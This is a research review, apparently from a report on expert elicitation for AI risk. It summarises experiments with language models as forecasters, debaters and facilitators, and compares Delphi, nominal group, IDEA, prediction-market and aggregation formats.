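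## Experiments with language models as discussants and facilitators

Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could hold a discussion in place of specialists who cannot meet, or help run a meeting of specialists. Researchers have tested both uses. Experiments on models also allow a comparison impossible with people, because a researcher can fill a group with exact copies of one member.

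### Models that estimate and forecast together

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed the procedure that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had used with people. Each model estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph. The three then exchanged short chat messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a number.

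On a logarithmic scale, the squared error was 0.230 for single answers, 0.195 for the average of a group's three answers and 0.164 for the agreed answer. The averages were therefore typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed answers by about 2.5. Discussion also worked better than showing the models one another's numbers. Averaging removed only 15 percent of the squared error of single answers. It would have removed about two thirds if the models' errors had been independent and centred on the truth, so the models mostly erred in the same direction.

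The same models also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. In both tasks, the answers the groups agreed on were more accurate than the averages of their members' first answers. The World Cup task is closest to a panel's work, because the answers did not exist yet. The groups' forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on a betting market, although the models could not look up any news and their training data ended almost a year or more before the tournament.

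On all three tasks, however, the best model working alone beat the mixed groups. The best model was Google's for the jars and the football and Anthropic's for the papers, so an office could not have known in advance which one to rely on.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested larger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. In groups of three, each model gave a probability, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The table shows the error of each group's median forecast, measured by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower is better.

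| Group | Background information | Before sharing reasons | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | A different part for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | A different part for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4 percent, roughly the same as raising the probability assigned to the correct answer from 61 to 62 percent. The improvement was statistically significant only when all three models had the same information (p = 0.017), and even that result would not remain significant after a strict correction for running four tests. Groups made up of copies of one model did not improve.

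Schneider and Schramm had expected the largest gains where each model held different information. But the background information did not detectably change even the first forecasts, so the models may have had little useful information to pool.

### Why copies of one model are not a panel

Copies of a model have had identical training, so their answers to the same question differ mainly because the software chooses words partly at random. Averaging the answers removes that randomness, but every copy still has the same gaps in its knowledge. One copy's reasons therefore add little that the others could not have produced, whereas a biosecurity specialist and an economist have read different things and watched different events.

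Models from different companies also share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula that Arbuzov applied to panels of judges, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. For example, two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads will always have the same error.

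Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models are more alike, even when the models come from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone.

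Simulated panels usually get their variety from assigned roles. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a Delphi procedure in which models act as both panelists and moderator, with different personas standing in for different expertise. This is appealing because few people know both AI and a particular field of risk, as the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes. But a model told that it is a biosecurity specialist still lacks what a specialist learns from years of watching trainees fail at a laboratory step, unless someone has written those observations down.

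### Models that hold different facts

Copies of a model can learn from one another if each has different facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this with 65 hidden-profile tasks and 15 models, using groups of three or four copies of the same model. In one task, the group must choose between a hill, a town reached by a tunnel and a city reached by a bridge. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge only by combining these facts.

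After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time. A single model with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The models failed mainly because they left facts out of the discussion. When Li and colleagues made every member disclose all its facts in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. Adding a secretary to summarise what members had already said raised accuracy only to 24.1 percent. Forced disclosure would probably help people less, because they tend to hold on to their first preferences.

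A less demanding procedure worked almost as well. For two rounds, each member shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Members then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0 percent accuracy this way. Telling one of the four members to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent.

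Li and colleagues kept most of these tasks because GPT-4.1 failed them when it had only some of the facts, so the low scores don't show how often models would fail on ordinary questions. Newer models may also do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, which scored 67.1 percent.

### People and models as judges of a debate

An office could also have models argue both sides of a question in front of its panel. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). The 507 human judges were not experts, and about half began with a mistaken belief about their topic.

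Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer and people could question it, accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). Combining the votes of people who had read a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with other judges for up to ten minutes did not improve accuracy (63.0 percent before, 62.2 after), perhaps because the judges had all read the same arguments and had few new facts to share.

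Models were less reliable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of seven model judges, giving some members correct beliefs and others mistaken ones. Deliberation raised the accuracy of panels drawn from several models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Panels made up of copies of a single model went from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, a change that could be due to chance. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, while in the mixed panels they gave up wrong answers more often.

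### A model that helps people exchange facts

A model can also help a human group without offering an opinion. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 138 groups of three strangers to choose among job candidates with or without such help. For each candidate, each member saw four ratings shared with the whole group and two that no other member saw. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

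GPT-5 followed the text chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too early. It acted only when it rated one of these steps as likely to help, and it had no access to the candidates' ratings. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 percent), and in 26 of 46 (56.5 percent) with either kind of facilitator. Groups with a shared facilitator also disclosed more of the six private ratings of the right candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7. But a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and facilitation made unanimity much more common, so some of the gain may come from persuading one dissenter in groups where the other two members were already right.

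GPT-4o, an earlier model, drew out more facts as a facilitator but did not improve decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups without a facilitator, and all five members contributed a new fact in 61 percent of them, compared with 39 percent of groups without one. The best city was chosen by 23 percent of groups with GPT-4o, 31 percent of unaided groups and 30 percent of groups with an untrained human facilitator, but these differences in choice could easily be due to chance.

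Sixty-three percent of the groups with GPT-4o would have picked the best city if they had added up the merits and faults they mentioned. The facts each member started with had favoured the same wrong city, and Alsobay and colleagues suggest that this first impression affected how members used what they heard later.

Córdova and colleagues used an easier task. Their participants' facts pointed to three different candidates, so one member of each group had reason to favour the right one from the start. Participants also knew that they only had to count exceptional ratings, so anyone with enough facts could prove the answer. The experiments also used different facilitators. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds to collect and tally facts, while GPT-5 chose when to step in and challenged early agreement. Only an experiment that varies these features separately could show which mattered most.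 Like the groups choosing a city, members of a panel on AI have no agreed rule for turning facts into an answer.

### When the AI is the most persuasive participant

Arguing for an alternative is the riskiest of the three steps GPT-5 could take. A facilitator without access to the correct answer may challenge a correct consensus as readily as a mistaken one, and a panel may find its arguments hard to resist.

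In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models and people tried to change the views of members of the British public on policy questions. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus that they could donate to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a model raised donations by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

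The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models' messages to human length and speed, the models made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners hardly noticed when claims were false.

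These were one-to-one chats with lay people. Specialists may be harder to persuade, since the models' advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But specialists are lay people outside their own field, as an economist is on laboratory technique. The effect on opinions had mostly faded after five to ten months, which would be too late for a panel that records its estimate the same afternoon.

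Models can also influence a group without trying to persuade anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and models described an abstract shape to one another over 40 rounds. When a third of the participants were models, the models contributed 61 percent of the words in the final shared description. The task had no right answer, so the result shows influence, not accuracy. Still, it suggests that an office should be careful about letting a model draft a panel's conclusions.

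On a panel about AI, the company that built the model may also have an interest in the forecast. An office could reduce these risks by keeping the model's messages short, having it present both sides, and asking for a source for every factual claim. Panelists should also write down their first estimates before they consult a model, since several people who ask the same one may pick up the same error from it. Spiro found no sign of this in Metaculus forecasts after ChatGPT's release, but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

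### Specialists and questions without known answers

None of these studies tests specialists on questions that nobody can yet answer. The facilitated groups were strangers recruited online, and the researchers had decided the right answers beforehand. The World Cup forecasts were about the future, but only models made them, and the results arrived within weeks. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) combines AI summaries with small panels of senior experts, but it aims to produce agreed guidance, which cannot be scored against later events as a forecast can.

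Specialists might gain more than strangers from a language-model facilitator that keeps track of a long, technical discussion. They might also ignore its prompts, or resent a summary that omits a qualification they consider essential. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning a facilitator to some specialist panels and scoring all the panels on AI questions that will have answers within a year. Until someone does this, the safest job for a model on a real panel is probably to list the facts each member has mentioned and ask who has something to add, because the panelists can check that list.

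## Trials of formats for combining judgments

After choosing its specialists, the office must choose an aggregation format, which is the procedure for collecting their judgments, letting them exchange information and combining the results. Researchers have compared the main formats for more than fifty years, mostly using students as participants, and have usually found small differences in accuracy.

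### How each format works

The simplest format is to ask each specialist separately and take the mean or median, which serves as the baseline for all the others.

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In its classical form, panelists first write down which issues matter, and a facilitator turns these into a questionnaire that each panelist answers alone. The facilitator then sends back the median and quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers) and may ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain their answer anonymously. Panelists answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The mean or median of the last round is the panel's forecast. Panelists never learn who gave which answer, so they can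 change their minds without losing face.

A group that uses the nominal group technique talks, unlike a nominal group. Its members write down their answers in silence, discuss them, and then answer again in private. The facilitator averages the final answers.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a more detailed version of the same sequence. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets it out in five steps:

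1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show the experts the results.
4. The experts discuss the question with a facilitator.
5. Each expert gives a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these.

When the question asks for a probability, experts give a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the bounds. The third step may have a drawback, because groups with hidden profiles did better when they exchanged facts before preferences.

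In facilitated consensus, a chair guides the discussion until everyone accepts a single number. The members in effect decide how much weight to give each person's view, but nobody can reconstruct those weights afterwards.

In a prediction market, group members trade contracts instead of discussing the question. Suppose a contract pays $1 if someone uses an AI system to help start an epidemic by 2035. A trader who puts the chance at 10 percent can expect to gain by buying the contract for less than 10 cents or selling it for more, so the price serves as the group's probability. In small groups, software called a market maker is always available to trade with, so members don't have to find a partner. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, point out that Delphi also gives the people who commissioned the forecast reasons for it, which may reassure those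 who see a market as a "black box".

Prediction markets are hard to use for distant events. At 4 percent interest, a dollar paid in nine years is worth about 70 cents today. Unless the market paid interest on stakes, even a trader who was certain of the epidemic would pay no more than about 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. Bets on human extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

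### Delphi's record

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments up to that time. Delphi groups were more accurate than separate answers combined by a formula in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured formats.

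The count of 12 to two is weaker evidence than it appears. According to Rowe and Wright's later article, only five of the 12 studies found a significant rise in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. In the remaining two, it helped only under certain conditions. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each gain, and Rowe and Wright caution that the improvement may not be worth the time and expense.

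Some individual studies bear closely on panels about AI. In 1971 Jolson and Rossow ran Delphi panels of computing staff and of naval personnel, which became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. The office's epidemic question takes every specialist partly outside their own field. Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would. In a 1975 study by Brockhoff, Delphi groups did better than face-to-face groups on factual questions and worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may have been harder.

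### Reasons or only statistics

Many experimenters showed participants only the mean or median of the group's answers and left out the reasons, which ought to be the most helpful part of Delphi. Two studies from the 1980s suggest that such feedback is no better than asking people the same question again, or is even worse, though one of the studies did include some written arguments.

In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three ways of having people revise their forecasts. Some participants answered again without any feedback, some saw means and medians, and some read the others' reasons but saw no averages. Those who read reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but their accuracy improved most because the changes they made tended to be towards the truth.

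Rowe and Wright therefore recommend collecting reasons from everyone, including people near the median, because panelists can reach similar numbers in different ways.

They also recommend between five and 20 experts with differing knowledge, and generally three rounds. There is little evidence for these figures. Brockhoff found no clear difference between panels of five, seven, nine and 11 people. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that group size affected how likely people were to change their forecasts but not how much the forecasts improved.

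Another recommendation is to ask for frequencies instead of probabilities where possible. In a 1991 experiment, students were overconfident about individual quiz answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. The office could ask how many of 1,000 amateur attempts would produce a usable organism, and convert the answer to a probability later.

### Trials of several formats at once

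Sniezek compared four techniques in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989). Students predicted the next month's sales at a campus shop from the previous 14 months' figures, first alone and then as a group. *Improving deliberation* summarises the results for four groups of five:

| Technique | How the group made its forecast | Reduction in error, compared with the average of first answers |
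|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Members chose the best forecaster among them, who then decided | 7.5% |
| Delphi | Members answered anonymously in rounds | 2.3% |
| Dialectic | Members listed reasons why the average might be too high or too low, then agreed | 1.3% |
| Consensus | Members talked until they agreed | 0.8% |

With so few groups, the order could easily be due to chance. Members also had the same sales figures, so they had few separate facts to exchange. The groups chose forecasters fairly well, but the discussion then drew the chosen forecasters towards the group's average, and their final forecasts had 8.5 percent more error than their first ones.

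Sniezek also found one of the largest improvements in Delphi's opening round, before anyone had received feedback. The participants had already made one forecast, so the second try may have helped. Rowe and Wright suggest that Delphi's first rounds may also be strong because people think harder when they expect others to see their answers. An office could get that benefit without a second round by telling its specialists that colleagues will read their answers.

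Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, ran a larger trial with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each format had 11 groups, most with four to six members. The students estimated ten percentages. For one, they were told that 4.1 percent of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and asked for the figure in 2000.

| Format | What members learned from one another | Average error, in percentage points |
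|---|---|---|
| Delphi, two rounds | Everyone's estimates, the averages and written comments | 5.62 |
| Nominal group technique | Estimates and reasons, in conversation | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | The current price | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Estimates and reasons, in conversation | 7.21 |

Delphi's error was 22 percent lower than the meetings' error, but the overall differences between the four formats were not statistically significant. Only Delphi significantly improved on the average of its members' first answers. It was more accurate than the meetings on two of the ten questions and less accurate on none. The markets were less accurate than the meetings on three questions and more accurate on none.

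Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, so discussion had little chance to provide its main advantage. The meetings also included no bosses or famous professors, which probably made them better than many real meetings. The markets had only a handful of novices, who could not explain their trades, so they are a poor test of markets with hundreds of experienced traders. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, also reports a field experiment in which markets and Delphi did equally well on long-term forecasts.

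The students liked the nominal group technique best and the markets least. Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their results. Since the nominal group technique's accuracy was close to Delphi's, an office might choose it to keep busy specialists willing to return. In earlier comparisons of the two that Rowe and Wright list, the nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in three.

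Becker and colleagues' experiment with 4,000 people compared text chat with a bare form of Delphi in which people exchanged only numbers. Chat improved the group's mean in 54 percent of trials and numbers alone improved it in 45 percent, but neither rate was distinguishable from chance. Chatting groups were significantly more likely to improve when their most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the true answer. Talkative people were about as accurate as quiet ones, so whether a group's most talkative member helped was mostly luck. Having participants write reasons of limited length might avoid this problem, but Becker and colleagues did not test that.

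### IDEA and weights based on past performance

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) reports how IDEA did in the tournament on world events that the superforecasters' team won. Over four years, 150 people, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, answered some of 155 questions in groups of about ten. They could read and discuss one another's reasons and sources online.

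Most participants' Brier scores improved after the discussion. No control group answered twice without talking, so part of the gain may have come from participants reconsidering their answers. These are also individual scores, which tend to improve whenever people's estimates converge. Participants who posted more comments and links had better scores, but keen forecasters would probably post more anyway. Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion, though people with narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

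IDEA does not prescribe a final formula, so organisers can give more weight to people with better records. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. Experts get more weight if they are well calibrated and give informative answers instead of very wide ranges. Hanea and colleagues calculated such weights for a group of the previous year's top performers. The weighted forecasts were slightly, but not significantly, more accurate than a plain average, and the comparison was biased in their favour because they were tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

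Hanea and colleagues also cite a stronger test by Colson and Cooke, who checked the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 54 of 73 professional panels. An office could copy this with questions about what AI systems will do in the coming year. But this would reward skill at short-term forecasting, and in the existential risk tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to people's views of the long run.

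### Choosing a formula

Unless the panel has agreed on one number or traded its way to a price, the office ends up with several answers to combine. For final answers of 2, 10 and 40 percent, three common formulas give:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40) / 3 | 0.173 |
| Median | The middle answer | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of (1/49 × 1/9 × 2/3) = 1/8.7 | 0.103 |

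The last formula first turns each probability into odds. Two percent is 1 to 49, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 40 percent is 2 to 3. The geometric mean of these odds is 1 to 8.7, which is a probability of 1 / 9.7, or 0.103.

The mean is so much higher because the largest answer supplies 40 of the 52 points in the sum. Using the mean is appropriate if the office thinks that one of the three specialists is right but cannot tell which, because the chance of an epidemic is then one third of each answer, added together. If each answer instead reflects some evidence and some error, the mean lets the most alarmed specialist nearly decide the result.

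The geometric mean of odds has the opposite weakness. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that this kind of pooling is sensitive to probabilities near zero. If the lowest answer were 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, the mean would fall only to 16.7 percent and the median would stay at 10 percent, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 1.9 percent. A single answer of exactly zero would make the panel's combined answer zero. Samotsvety Forecasting, a small team of successful forecasters, removes the extreme answers before taking the geometric mean of odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

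The choice of method for combining answers matters little when the answers are close together. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared ways of combining ten forecasts from a language-model system on 1,610 questions. The mean had an error score of 0.1140, a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes, had 0.1142, and a single forecast had 0.1182. Experts' answers on AI risk can differ by a factor of several hundred, so an office should calculate the combined result in more than one way and publish the individual answers too.

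### When to push the average further

Extremizing means moving a combined probability further from some starting point, usually by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 1 to 8.7 become 1 to 25.7, and the panel's probability falls from 0.103 to 0.037.

Moving a panel's average probability further from 50% can correct a fault of averaging when the experts hold different evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one separate toss, and both see heads. Each should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, so their average is 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses would say 3/4. If the experts had watched the same toss, 2/3 would be right and adjusting it would be a mistake.

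*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the right power depends on how much evidence the experts have in common. The table gives the power for the two specialists in the polarization example. Each had evidence that multiplied the odds by four, raising their estimate from 20 to 50 percent.

| Evidence in common | Combined effect on the odds | Power | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
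| None | × 16 | 2 | 80% |
| Half | × 8 | 1.5 | 67% |
| All | × 4 | 1 | 50% |

Even specialists from different fields, who might seem ideal candidates for extremizing, may all have moved from their starting points mainly because of the same few reports about AI. If so, extremizing counts those reports, and any errors in them, more than once. Only comparing the specialists' reasons would reveal the overlap.

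The office would also need to know where the specialists started, because the plain formula pushes away from 50 percent. Applying the power of 1.5 to the movement from a shared starting point instead gives very different results for the same answers of 2, 10 and 40 percent:

| Shared starting point | Panel's probability after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 27.9% |

Extremizing has usually improved the averages of ordinary forecasters. However, *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) found that the averages of superforecaster teams often needed little or no extremizing, because each member's forecast already used nearly all the information available to the team. The same should be true of a panel whose members have shared their reasons well. An office that wants to extremize should therefore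 use the answers members gave separately before discussion, and a power that has worked on similar past questions. It has no such questions for 2035, so it would be safer not to extremize those forecasts.

### Formats and the failures they prevent

The table compares the formats on four failures: members copy one another, facts known to one person never reach the others, the most confident or talkative person gets too much influence, and discussion pushes the panel further in the direction it already leaned. "Tested" means that researchers have examined the point in experiments, though often with a similar procedure rather than the format itself, and usually without specialists. "Inferred" means that the point follows only from how the format works.

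| Format | Copying | Lost facts | Misplaced confidence | One-sided shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean or median of separate answers | Prevented (tested) | Not prevented (tested) | Prevented if everyone has equal weight (inferred) | Prevented (inferred) |
| Delphi with statistics only | Delayed until members see the average (tested) | Not prevented (inferred) | Reduced, as nobody can dominate (inferred) | Reduced, as members hear no new arguments (tested) |
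| Delphi with reasons | Reduced (tested) | Reduced if members write down what only they know (inferred) | Reduced by anonymity (inferred) | Not prevented if most reasons favour one side (inferred) |
| Nominal group technique and IDEA | Reduced by separate first answers (tested) | Reduced if facts come before preferences (tested) | Not prevented, as talkative members gain influence (tested) | Not prevented in like-minded groups without a moderator (tested) |
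| Facilitated consensus | Not prevented unless members first answer alone (tested) | Reduced, but decisions do not always improve (tested) | Depends on the facilitator (inferred) | Reduced by rules and balanced papers (tested) |
| Prediction market | Reduced, as traders profit by correcting the price (inferred) | Not prevented, as prices carry no reasons (inferred) | Not prevented until bad bets lose money (inferred) | Reduced, as traders exchange no arguments (inferred) |
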